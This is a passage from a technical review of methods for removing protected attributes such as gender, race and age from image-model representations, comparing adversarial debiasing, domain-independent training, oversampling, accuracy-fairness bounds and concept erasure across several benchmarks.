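Colour therefore doesn't help classify the test images, and a network that relies on it loses accuracy. This makes accuracy a measure of fairness too, so a method can't do well on one by sacrificing the other. The design also shows how well an unbiased network would do, which nobody knows for real photographs of men and women. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S correctly classified 89.0% of the colour test images. The same network correctly classified 93.0% when trained only on greyscale images and 95.1% when trained only on colour images. The network trained on the skewed data did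 worse than the greyscale one, even though its training data included colour images, because it tended to assign colour images to the five mostly-colour classes.

Wang, Qinami and colleagues also report a bias score. For each class, they take the test images that the network assigns to it, calculate the share that is in the more common version (colour or greyscale), and subtract 0.5. They then average over the classes. If a network labels 574 colour images and 426 greyscale images as "ship", the score for that class is 0.074. Scores range from 0 (best) to 0.5 (worst).

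### How the methods work

Oversampling draws the rare images more often, here 19 times as often as the common ones, so that the network trains on each class equally often in colour and in greyscale. The repeated images add no information, and a network can memorize them. Without random cropping and flipping to vary the copies, accuracy was only 79.2%.

The comparison includes two adversarial losses. The first, uniform confusion, trains the encoder to make the adversary predict 50% colour and 50% greyscale, using the same loss as DebFace. The second reverses the adversary's gradient and uses a projection to remove the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. If the task gradient for two weights is (3, 1) and the adversary's gradient is (1, 0), the projection deletes the 3, because a step in that direction would also help the adversary. The network then receives (0,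 1) minus λ times (1, 0), where a larger λ gives more weight to removing the protected attribute.

Domain-discriminative training instead teaches the network to recognize the attribute. The network has 20 classes, such as "colour ship" and "greyscale ship", and a correction at prediction time divides each class's probability by its share of the training images. Suppose most training images of ships are in colour and most of trucks are in greyscale, and the network gives a greyscale photograph a probability of 0.30 for "greyscale truck" and 0.08 for "greyscale ship". Greyscale trucks made up 9.5% of the training images and greyscale ships 0.5%. Dividing gives about 3 for the truck and 16 for the ship, so the answer changes to "ship". The network then adds the colour and greyscale values for each object.

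Domain-independent training uses one encoder with two ten-way classifiers, one for colour and one for greyscale. Each training image updates only the classifier for its own group. To classify an image, the network adds the two classifiers' scores for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. The greyscale classifier was trained on 19 times as many trucks as ships, so it is biased towards "truck". The colour classifier is biased towards "ship" by about the same amount, so adding the scores largely cancels the two biases.

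| Method on CIFAR-10S | Bias | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.074 | 88.5% |
| Oversampling | 0.066 | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 0.101 | 83.8% |
| Adversarial, gradient projection | 0.094 | 84.1% |
| Domain-discriminative, no correction | misprinted | 87.3% |
| Domain-discriminative, corrected | 0.040 | 90.3% |
| Domain-independent, own group's classifier | 0.069 | 88.9% |
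| Domain-independent, summed scores | 0.004 | 92.0% |

The misprinted score is 0.844, which is above the measure's maximum. Both adversarial methods lowered accuracy by more than four points and raised the bias. Domain-independent training nearly eliminated the bias, and its 92.4% accuracy on colour images came close to the 93.0% of the network trained on greyscale alone. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gains. Averaging the outputs of five ordinary networks, with five times as many weights in total, gave 90.0%, about the same as the corrected discriminative network.

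The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the greyscale images with pictures of similar objects from ImageNet, a larger photo collection. Accuracy was 79.4% without debiasing, 74.1% and 73.1% with the two adversarial losses, and 83.5% with domain-independent training. Oversampling reached 78.6%, slightly worse than no debiasing, because the network overfitted to the few ImageNet pictures it saw repeatedly.

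### CelebA: oversampling wins

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to recognize attributes such as smiling, and gender was the protected attribute. Among images with a given attribute, the more common gender accounts for 80% on average. Wang, Qinami and colleagues weighted the mAP so that men and women with an attribute counted equally. If 20 men and 80 women have wavy hair, each man counts as 2.5 people and each woman as 0.625, so both groups total 50. Amplification in the table is the older measure based on how often labels and genders occur together. A negative value means the predictions are more evenly split between men and women than the true labels are.

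| Method on CelebA | Weighted mAP | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Domain-discriminative, no correction | 73.8 | 0.007 |
| Domain-independent, own gender's classifier | 73.8 | 0.009 |
| Domain-independent, summed scores | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

Adversarial training again did worse than no debiasing, losing 2.8 points, slightly more than the roughly two points it lost on COCO and imSitu. Plain oversampling did better on both measures here than domain-independent training, the method the paper recommends. The researchers attribute this to the size of the data set, the milder imbalance and the similarity of the two groups, all of which make memorizing repeated images less of a problem. Domain-independent training improved 24 of the 34 attributes tested, including every attribute for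 which one gender made up more than 80% of the positive images. For less skewed attributes, splitting the examples between two classifiers could hurt performance more than it helped.

### Why did adversarial training do badly?

Wang, Qinami and colleagues blame redundant encoding, where other features can stand in for the protected attribute. A bank that hides applicants' gender may still infer it from a job such as nursing, but it needs their employment history to assess the loan. An encoder that must defeat an adversary has to discard such features too. In plots of the learned representations, mixing colour with greyscale images also blurred the boundaries between object classes.

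As further evidence, they took a network trained only on colour images, which had no reason to learn the difference between colour and greyscale, and trained a linear classifier on its features to tell the two apart. The classifier was right 82% of the time. They conclude that forcing the network to lose this information would make it worse at recognising objects. But the result shows only that networks pick up this information, not that they need it. If an encoder began by converting every photograph to greyscale, its features would reveal nothing about whether the original was in colour beyond what the object implies. Judging by the 93.0% for the network trained on greyscale images, it would also beat every method in the comparison.

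The adversary would penalize even this encoder, because the planted bias makes the object's class a redundant feature that reveals colour. Anyone who recognizes the object in a training image can guess whether the image was in colour and be right 95% of the time. To defeat the adversary completely, the network would have to assign the same share of colour and greyscale images to the five mostly-colour classes. But 95% of the colour training images belong in those classes, and only 5% of the greyscale ones do. Whatever that share is, the network's error rates on the colour and greyscale halves add up to at least 90%, so it can classify at most 55% of the training images correctly.

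This penalty should be smaller when the correlation is weaker. An adversary that also received the true class, like the one Madras and colleagues used for equalized odds, would largely avoid the penalty, but the comparison did not include one.

Adversarial training lowered the networks' accuracy at recognizing objects and still didn't hide the attribute. A linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang, Qinami and colleagues use the drop to check that the adversary worked. They don't specify whether they tested on skewed images, where recognizing the object alone would give 95%, or on balanced ones, but the attribute was still detectable either way.

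Tuning may explain part of the gap. The adversarial networks trained for 500 passes with Adam instead of the standard 200 passes with ordinary gradient descent, and there is no undebiased network trained with Adam for comparison. But the researchers tuned the settings on 10,000 held-out images, and other combinations of layers and losses gave similar results. On CelebA, they searched widely and chose the adversarial network with the highest mAP among those where a gender classifier's accuracy had dropped by at least 1%. Task performance still clearly fell, even though this standard of removal was undemanding.

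The better methods need group labels in training, as the adversary does, but their success doesn't depend on knowing the group at prediction time. Domain-independent training did worse when it used only the classifier for the image's own group, which had learned five of its ten classes from 250 images each. These methods do rely on the correlation between class and group disappearing at test time. If test images of ships were still mostly in colour, the correction towards equal shares would produce errors.

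They also need enough data. Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, kept only 5% of CIFAR-10S, which left about a dozen rare images per class. Accuracy on colour images was 41.0% without debiasing and 41.5% with domain-discriminative training, which had lost almost all of its advantage. It was 59.3% with domain-independent training, compared with 65.6% for a network trained on greyscale versions of the same images.

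Wang, Qinami and colleagues also left out two simple alternatives: dropping images from the larger groups and giving rare images more weight in the loss. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, found both "surprisingly competitive" on many benchmarks and recommended trying them first because they need little compute.

### Chest X-rays within one hospital

Yang and colleagues studied a real bias instead of a planted one. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 357,000 chest X-rays from Boston, to detect one of three conditions or to recognize X-rays with no finding. The protected attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The comparison covered six training methods:

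- ordinary training
- resampling to balance the groups
- GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss
- DANN, the gradient-reversal method of Ganin and Lempitsky
- CDANN, a conditional version that hides the group among patients with the same diagnosis
- averaging the network's weights over the course of training

To measure how much demographic information a network encoded, Yang and colleagues froze it and trained a new logistic regression on its features to predict the group. Because this classifier is linear, it could miss information encoded nonlinearly. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in underdiagnosis, meaning how often the network misses a disease or declares an ill patient healthy. The gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 was as large as 30 percentage points.

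Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognize X-rays with no finding, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung. The networks were trained with different settings, and a setting that affects both the encoding and the gap could produce these correlations even if neither causes the other.

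Askari and Golnari (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* by changing only the encoding. They took embeddings of 15,000 patients' X-rays from two medical encoders, erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could use, and trained small networks on the result to make diagnoses. The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with one encoder and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other, while diagnostic AUC dropped by only 0.01 to 0.02. Age information therefore seems to contribute to the gap. But a nonlinear attacker could still predict sex from the second encoder's embeddings with an AUC of 0.994, so a method can make predictions fairer while giving almost no privacy.

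Within the Boston data, several methods reduced unfairness with little apparent loss of performance. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with a similar AUC. However, when the task was to recognize X-rays with no finding, the fairer networks had lower average precision. The reliability of their predicted probabilities also differed more between groups, which would matter to a doctor acting on a stated risk of 20%.

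### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five collections from other institutions, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston generally diagnosed well elsewhere, but their fairness in Boston did not reliably predict their fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from strongly positive to negative. It was negative in five and weak in three more.

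One network trained on Californian X-rays had almost no gap between men and women on images from the same source. The gap widened on the Boston images, where the rate at which the network misclassified ill patients as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of using the Boston data alone to choose a network that would be fair on patients elsewhere. They considered only networks whose AUC was close to the best. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps on external data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap on external data.

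The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the certainty of this result. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 test settings, and p-values computed this way shrink as the number of resamples grows. The 42 settings also aren't independent, because they share data sets and networks. The result is a good reason to test removal when a model will move between hospitals, but it doesn't prove that removal will do better than other methods at a new hospital.

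### Why the two comparisons differ

Both studies found that ordinary networks pick up the protected attribute and make unequal errors, and both measured the remaining information with linear attackers only. They disagree about adversarial training partly because they defined success differently. Wang, Qinami and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy on a balanced test set, while Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest gap among networks that passed a performance threshold. A method that makes everyone's results slightly worse but more equal would score lower on the first measure and could score better on the second. The X-ray study also did not test domain-independent training, so it can't show that adversarial removal is better than that method.

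Adversarial removal also loses more task information when the protected attribute is strongly correlated with the task label. In CIFAR-10S, the object class almost determines whether an image is in colour. An X-ray diagnosis is much less predictive of a patient's age or race, so an encoder can hide the group while losing less of the information needed for diagnosis.

A third difference is how the test data relate to the training data. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removal can't be both effective and harmless when the test and training data have the same distribution. Their argument assumes an ideal ordinary encoder that keeps only what helps with the task. If such an encoder contains information about the protected attribute, that information must have improved its predictions on the training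 data and would also improve them on test data of the same kind. Removing it must therefore make the predictions worse. Removal can be harmless only if the correlation disappears after training.

Real encoders don't meet the assumption. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier, for example, retained information about race. Some of what an adversary removes may therefore be useless for the task. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss in task performance, so it is compatible with the small loss of AUC in the Boston data.

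The theorem helps explain why DANN looked better at other hospitals, where correlations from Boston may no longer hold. But the training correlation also disappears in the CIFAR-10S test set, and adversarial training still failed there. Removal can help when the data change, but the training objective can still destroy information the task needs.

### Adversarial removal in a 2026 benchmark

The most relevant recent benchmark is NH-Fair, presented in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026). It compares 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image data sets, including faces, skin lesions and birds. The adversarial method is LAFTR, developed by Madras and colleagues. Tan, Hu and Zhang tuned ordinary training and each of the 13 methods separately on each data set. In many earlier studies, researchers tuned ordinary training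 less carefully than the method they were proposing.

The benchmark measures whether each group does better or worse than with ordinary training. The table counts data sets by outcome for six of the methods. RandAugment randomly rotates, shifts or brightens the training images. It uses no group labels and is not a fairness method. FSCL trains the encoder to place images of the same class close together even when they come from different groups.

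| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR (adversarial) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate classifiers per group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

LAFTR did best at deciding whether a person's face is visible, where it raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.7% and narrowed the gap between men and women from 4.3 to 2.8 points. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, it lowered the AUC from 88.4 to 86.7 (on a scale of 100) and widened the gap between age groups from 4.1 to 6.2 points. LAFTR narrowed the gap between groups on only two of the seven data sets. Adversarial removal thus ranks roughly in the middle of the methods compared and doesn't reliably improve on well-tuned ordinary training.

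Tan and colleagues recommend trying data augmentation first and describe its gains in parity as consistent. Their results support the gains in accuracy better than the gains in parity. RandAugment mostly helped both groups, but on five of the seven data sets it left a wider accuracy gap between them than ordinary training did.

The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that the CIFAR-10S ranking is general. On Waterbirds, where the planted correlation is between a bird and its background, the benchmark's version of separate classifiers, for which it cites Wang, Qinami and colleagues, lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 74.6% and widened the gap from 2.9 to 20.4 points. Several other methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on photographs of people, so Tan and colleagues warn that planted correlations may be easier to fix than real disparities.

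*VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source toolkit for comparing bias-mitigation methods, includes domain-independent training but lists no adversarial removal method. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies the task of outlining objects when the training outlines are less accurate for one group. Adversarial training brought little or no improvement on faces, but on microscope images of cells it had the smallest gap between groups on one of two measures of overlap.

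NH-Fair evaluates only the predictions, not what an attacker could learn from the representation. On CelebA, LAFTR recognized wavy hair with 86.55% accuracy, compared with 86.57% for ordinary training. The selection rules favoured settings that did no harm, so the chosen setting may have removed very little information about gender.

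## How much task performance removal must cost: bounds and estimates

Adversarial training usually lowered task performance in the experiments described so far. Better training might have avoided some of that loss, but some is unavoidable because it comes from the data. If a label is more common in one group than in the other, predictions that are independent of the group must contain errors, whatever method produces them.

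### The minimum error under demographic parity

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom a label is true. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The proof uses only the predictions, so the bound holds for every encoder.

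Let a and b be the base rates in the two groups, where a is larger, and let s be the share of people the classifier labels positive. Demographic parity requires s to be the same in both groups.

1. In the first group, the label is true of a share a, but the classifier assigns it to a share s. It must be wrong about at least |a − s| of the group.
2. For the same reason, it must be wrong about at least |s − b| of the second group.
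3. The sum |a − s| + |s − b| is at least a − b, because going from a to b by way of s can't be shorter than going directly.

Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a set of photographs are athletes.

| Share labelled "athlete" in both groups | Minimum error, men | Minimum error, women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

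The two groups' error rates sum to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy can't exceed 80%. The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If women made up only 10% of the data, a classifier that labelled 60% of each group as athletes could have an overall error rate of 4%, all of it from errors on women. Overall accuracy after debiasing can therefore be high even when the smaller group loses a lot of accuracy.

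The 90% minimum error on the CIFAR-10S training images, described earlier, is a case of this bound in which the label is "belongs to a mostly-colour class" and the base rates are 95% and 5%.

Removing only part of the protected information lowers the minimum sum of the error rates. If the classifier labels 10 percentage points more men than women as athletes, the error rates must add up to at least 30%. Madras and colleagues showed that for any classifier that uses a given representation, this gap can't exceed the best attacker's score. If the best possible attacker recognizes 55% of the men and 55% of the women (a score of 0.1), the error rates must therefore also add up to at least 30%.

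Zhao and Gordon also trained an adversary on census records, where the task was to predict whether income was above $50,000. It was for 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, a difference of 0.197. A larger adversary weight favours removal. The last column of the table is 0.197 minus the parity gap.

| Adversary weight | Demographic-parity gap | Sum of error rates | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|
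| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

These results agree with the bound but hardly test it. The ordinary network's error rates already added up to more than 0.197, so under the bound even perfect parity required no additional errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the sum by 0.065 but narrowed the gap by only 0.004. The bound accounts for almost none of that increase, which probably came from training too hard against the adversary.

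### Where the bound requires no loss

If the groups have equal base rates, the bound is zero. Removal can still reduce task performance, because the image features that reveal the label may also reveal the group, and the bound doesn't take the images into account. The bound depends on the base rates in the test data, so a correlation that exists only in the training data imposes no minimum loss at a new hospital. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't directly limit average precision or AUC.

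The bound doesn't apply to equalized odds either, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. However, He and colleagues show that hiding the attribute among people with the same label generally conflicts with hiding it perfectly across the whole population.

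Removal can also help with accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon proved that similar representations limit the difference between the groups' error rates if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On the census records, the difference fell only slightly, from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 with the largest adversary weight.

### Label-space and data-space trade-offs

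*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates how well a model could do with the images actually available, which a minimum performance loss calculated from base rates doesn't show. It estimates two curves, each giving the highest possible accuracy at every level of disparity between groups.

The label-space trade-off is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach at each parity gap, even if it knew everyone's true label and group. It depends only on how the label and the attribute are associated. In the athlete example, with equal numbers of men and women, the best accuracy is 80% at a parity gap of zero, 90% at 20 points and 100% at 40 points. The data-space trade-off is the best accuracy that a model can reach by learning from the images. Its curve can't lie above the label-space curve, and lies below it when the images don't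 fully reveal the label.

The two curves divide the plot into three regions:

- Below the data-space curve, a model can reach the result with the data available.
- Between the curves, it would need additional data.
- Above the label-space curve, no method can succeed.

A model far below the data-space curve therefore needs better training, but improving a model already on the curve requires better data. The curve that the BriarPatch experiment produced by varying λ showed only what one kind of patch achieved.

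### Kernel dependence measures

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the curves by replacing the adversary with a formula that measures statistical dependence. Comparing group averages, as the BriarPatch's relaxed objective does, would miss nonlinear patterns, such as scores that vary more among men than among women.

Kernel methods test for such patterns without listing the possible functions. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. The best-known kernel measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) also uses it for removal. A simple version of HSIC works as follows.

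1. For every pair of people, calculate the similarity of their representations, from near 0 for distant vectors to 1 for identical ones.
2. For every pair, write 1 if they belong to the same protected group and 0 if they don't.
3. Adjust both tables so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the matching entries and take the average.

The formula gives a high value when people with similar representations tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, the value is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Unlike an adversary, the formula needs no training of its own.

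HSIC depends on the scale of the vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) shows that shrinking every vector towards zero brings HSIC close to zero, even though the vectors carry as much information as before. The relaxed objective for the BriarPatch had the same weakness. One remedy is to adjust the kernel to the current spread of the vectors, as Simai and colleagues do during training.

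Dehdashtian and colleagues use a simpler relative of HSIC, the sum of squared covariances between each number in the encoder's output and functions of the protected attribute. They hold the output's variance roughly fixed so that the encoder can't lower this penalty by shrinking its output. The encoder can be highly nonlinear, but the penalty is weak. When the attribute consists of a few groups, the penalty is zero once their average outputs are equal. Akbari and colleagues note that this kind of linear removal after a nonlinear mapping guarantees independence only if the mapped data are roughly normally distributed.

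### How U-FaTE traces the curve

The estimator, U-FaTE, has a feature extractor based on ResNet-18, followed by an encoder. It works as follows.

1. Run a batch of images through the feature extractor.
2. With the features fixed, calculate the encoder that maximizes (1 − λ) × (dependence on the task label) − λ × (dependence on the protected attribute).
3. With the encoder fixed, adjust the feature extractor by a gradient step on the same objective. Repeat these steps for further batches.
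4. Train a classifier on the encoder's output, and record its accuracy and the disparity between groups.
5. Start again with another value of λ, from 0 to just under 1. A larger λ favours removal.

For equalized odds, step 2 measures dependence on the protected attribute only among images with the same true label.

The best encoder has a closed-form solution, so it can be calculated directly instead of approached gradually. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. The first has covariance 0.4 with the label and 0.3 with the attribute. The second has covariance 0.3 with the label and 0 with the attribute. The encoder outputs a weighted sum of the two, also with variance 1.

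| λ | Weights on the two features | Covariance with the label | Covariance with the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16, 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Close to 1 | 0, 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The first reduction in protected-attribute information barely lowers task performance, but removing all of it means discarding the more informative feature. With real images, the calculation is still an eigenvalue problem, but with many more features. It is exact only while the features stay fixed, so training the feature extractor can still end in a poor solution.

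In these experiments, the encoder output a single number per image, chosen for one yes-or-no task. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured the disparity of the resulting predictions and did not train new attackers to recover the protected attribute from that number. The curves therefore show how much task performance is lost when predictions on one task are made fair. The loss from hiding an attribute in an embedding meant for many tasks could be quite different.

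### Adversarial methods compared with the curves

On CelebA, the task was to recognize high cheekbones, and the protected attribute combined sex and age into four groups. The three measures of disparity were demographic parity, equalized odds, and equal opportunity, which compares how often the classifier recognizes high cheekbones in the members of each group who have them.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve is almost flat at 100% accuracy, because a perfect classifier satisfies both. Dehdashtian and colleagues, describing results for CelebA and a set of census records together, put the data-space curve about 20 points lower where they allowed a large disparity and about 40 points lower where they allowed little. Accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%, not far above chance, as they tightened the limit on disparity. Base rates can't explain this drop. Either the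 visible signs of high cheekbones overlap with those of sex and age, or the estimator failed to find better solutions.

Standard adversarial training could reach every level of disparity, but it was the least stable of the five methods compared, and its results varied widely between runs. An earlier closed-form kernel method was the most stable and came closest to the data-space curve, but it could not cover the whole range of disparity. The CelebA results appear only as graphs, but exact figures are available for FairFace, another face dataset, where the task was to recognize a person's sex and the protected attribute was race. Each cell gives accuracy, then disparity in percentage points. FairHSIC uses an HSIC penalty instead of an adversary.

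| Measure of disparity | Standard adversarial | FairHSIC | Data-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 93.39%, 1.34 | 91.02%, 1.33 | 96.17%, 0.26 |
| Equalized odds | 91.60%, 3.04 | 93.43%, 2.13 | 97.93%, 1.13 |
| Demographic parity | 92.49%, 6.09 | 91.41%, 5.91 | 94.39%, 3.08 |

Sex and race are nearly unrelated in FairFace, and a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of only 3.1 points, so accuracy and fairness conflict little. Yet adversarial training was 1.9 to 6.3 points less accurate than the estimate and had larger disparities. If the estimate is right, the method caused those losses.

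### More than 1,000 pretrained models

Dehdashtian and colleagues also placed over 1,000 off-the-shelf models on the same plots. More than 100 were versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with captions, without training for the task. On CelebA, all the CLIP versions were far below the data-space curve, perhaps because captions rarely mention cheekbones. On FairFace they were much more accurate, but the more accurate versions tended to have larger disparities.

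The other models were more than 900 supervised image networks. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each network's representations. The most accurate networks on CelebA reached the data-space curve, but only at its unfair end, with disparities of more than 11 points in equal opportunity and equalized odds and more than 20 in demographic parity. The paper describes the more accurate networks as fairer on CelebA, but it also reports that these disparities rose with accuracy, which means they were less fair.

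On FairFace, a few networks lay above the data-space curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that pretraining on huge image collections moved these networks into the region that requires extra data. That is plausible, but an estimated curve that was too low would produce the same result.

### Errors in the estimated curve

U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best solution, so the true curve may lie above the estimate. The estimate may also be too high for new images, because a network can partly memorize the ones it was trained on. Dehdashtian and colleagues say they used all available samples to estimate the curves, setting none aside for testing, to find the best achievable result without a loss from training to test data. Some of the distance between a debiasing method and the curve could therefore be the ordinary drop in performance on unseen data.

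They ran each experiment with five random seeds, which measures variation between training runs but not the error from using a limited set of images. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) illustrate this sampling error in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, where they tested one model on two different samples from COMPAS, a collection of criminal-justice records. One of the curves looked clearly worse between 62% and 66% accuracy, although only the test sample had changed.

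Taufiq and colleagues calculate confidence intervals from held-out data. For accuracy, a simple version of the margin is √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of test images and α is the accepted chance of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 1 point with 20,000. Disparity estimates are less certain, because each group contains only some of the images. They call a method suboptimal only if its disparity lies above the whole interval for its accuracy. They also reduce computation at least tenfold by training a single network that takes λ as an input, so one training run gives the whole curve.

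### How much information perfect erasure can keep

An owner who shares an embedding may not know what recipients will use it for, so accuracy on one task is too narrow a measure of what removal loses. A more general measure, from information theory, is how much information the representation keeps. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that perfect erasure can keep at most H(X|A), the information that remains in the representation X once the attribute A is known. For example, suppose an encoder produces four vectors equally often, two only for men and two only for women. Each vector carries two bits of information, one of which is the person's gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most one bit.

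This limit is generous because gender can account for at most one bit when there are two groups, and a typical embedding carries far more. An owner can reach the limit by pairing each vector from the men's group with an equally common vector from the women's group and replacing both with the same output.

If the groups' vectors don't pair up in this way, an erasure function can reach the limit only by using randomness. The 2025 paper incorrectly states that no function can reach it. In the next table, men's two vectors are equally common and women's are not. Each number is a percentage of all men or of all women.

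| Original vector | Share of group | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 2 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Woman 1 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The outputs occur in the same proportions, 50, 40 and 10, in both groups, so the output contains no information about gender. Someone who knows the output and the person's gender can still work out the original vector, so no other information is lost.

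But the number of bits an output keeps doesn't determine how useful it is. If the owner pairs male athletes with female non-athletes, the output keeps just as many bits, but a recipient who doesn't know the person's gender can't tell who is an athlete. Zhao and Gordon's minimum also applies to every yes-or-no task, however many bits the output keeps.

The proof assumes a finite set of possible vectors and no overlap between the groups. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the result to continuous representations, with a separate invertible mapping for each group. Choosing the right mapping requires knowing which group a vector came from, and real groups overlap, so some vectors go through the wrong one. Exact erasure without other losses is therefore not achievable in practice.

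Simai and colleagues give a condition that is easier to train for. They train a decoder to rebuild the original representation from the erased version plus the protected attribute. If the decoder rebuilds it perfectly and the erased version is independent of the attribute, the erased version has kept as much information as possible. This assumes that everything else in the representation is unrelated to the attribute, which is rarely true of people.

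They tested what happens when the assumption fails, using artificial data built from three hidden numbers. They varied how strongly an attribute with four equally common values depended on the first number. The attacker's accuracy stayed at 25% throughout, as expected from guessing. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from the erased version, while the first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) includes a similar impossibility result for image generators, where perfectly erasing a concept must damage related concepts that are entangled with it.

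Removing a protected attribute from real embeddings often lowers task accuracy more than it has to, at least for text, so the loss measured with one method can be much larger than the data require. On short biographies, with profession as the task, Simai and colleagues reduced an attacker's accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept about 74% accuracy on profession. At a similar level of removal, Akbari and colleagues' method kept about 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it used the profession labels during erasure.

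Akbari and colleagues had themselves improved on earlier methods, whose best results left attackers 8 to 14 points above chance. They also found that how much accuracy is lost depends on the model that computes the embeddings. With embeddings from the language model DeepSeek and access to the profession labels, their method removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy. The loss was larger with the older model BERT.

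Removal reduced task performance more when they skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets came from one racial group and 80% of the sad ones from the other. They attribute this to a biased estimate of dependence, but the difference in base rates may be a simpler explanation. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, 80% of one group's tweets would be happy and 20% of the other's, so the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 60% for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity.

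## Debiasing pretrained vision transformers and vision-language models

Many image systems now start from an encoder that someone else trained. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million images and their captions. Few of its users could afford to repeat that training with an adversary, and most don't have the original data. Users also apply the same encoder to many tasks, so accuracy on one task is again too narrow a measure of how much removing a protected attribute hurts performance.

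CLIP also compares images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same size, and it scores the match between an image and a sentence by the cosine similarity of their vectors. To search for "a photo of a smart person", a user encodes the sentence and ranks the images by similarity. For zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the task, the user encodes one caption per class and picks the one closest to the image. Gender can affect the result through the image embedding or the text embedding, so a method that changes only one of them leaves any bias from the other in place.

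### Learned tokens in front of the query

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) adapted adversarial training to CLIP while keeping both encoders frozen. Training changes only two tokens placed before each text query. Tokens normally represent words or parts of words, but these two are vectors of adjustable numbers.

1. Write ten queries for which gender should be irrelevant, such as "a photo of a good person", and the same with "evil", "smart", "criminal" and so on. Put the two tokens in front of each.
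2. Calculate the similarity of every query to each face in a batch with gender labels. Each face now has ten numbers.
3. Train the adversary, a small network with two hidden layers, to predict gender from those ten numbers.
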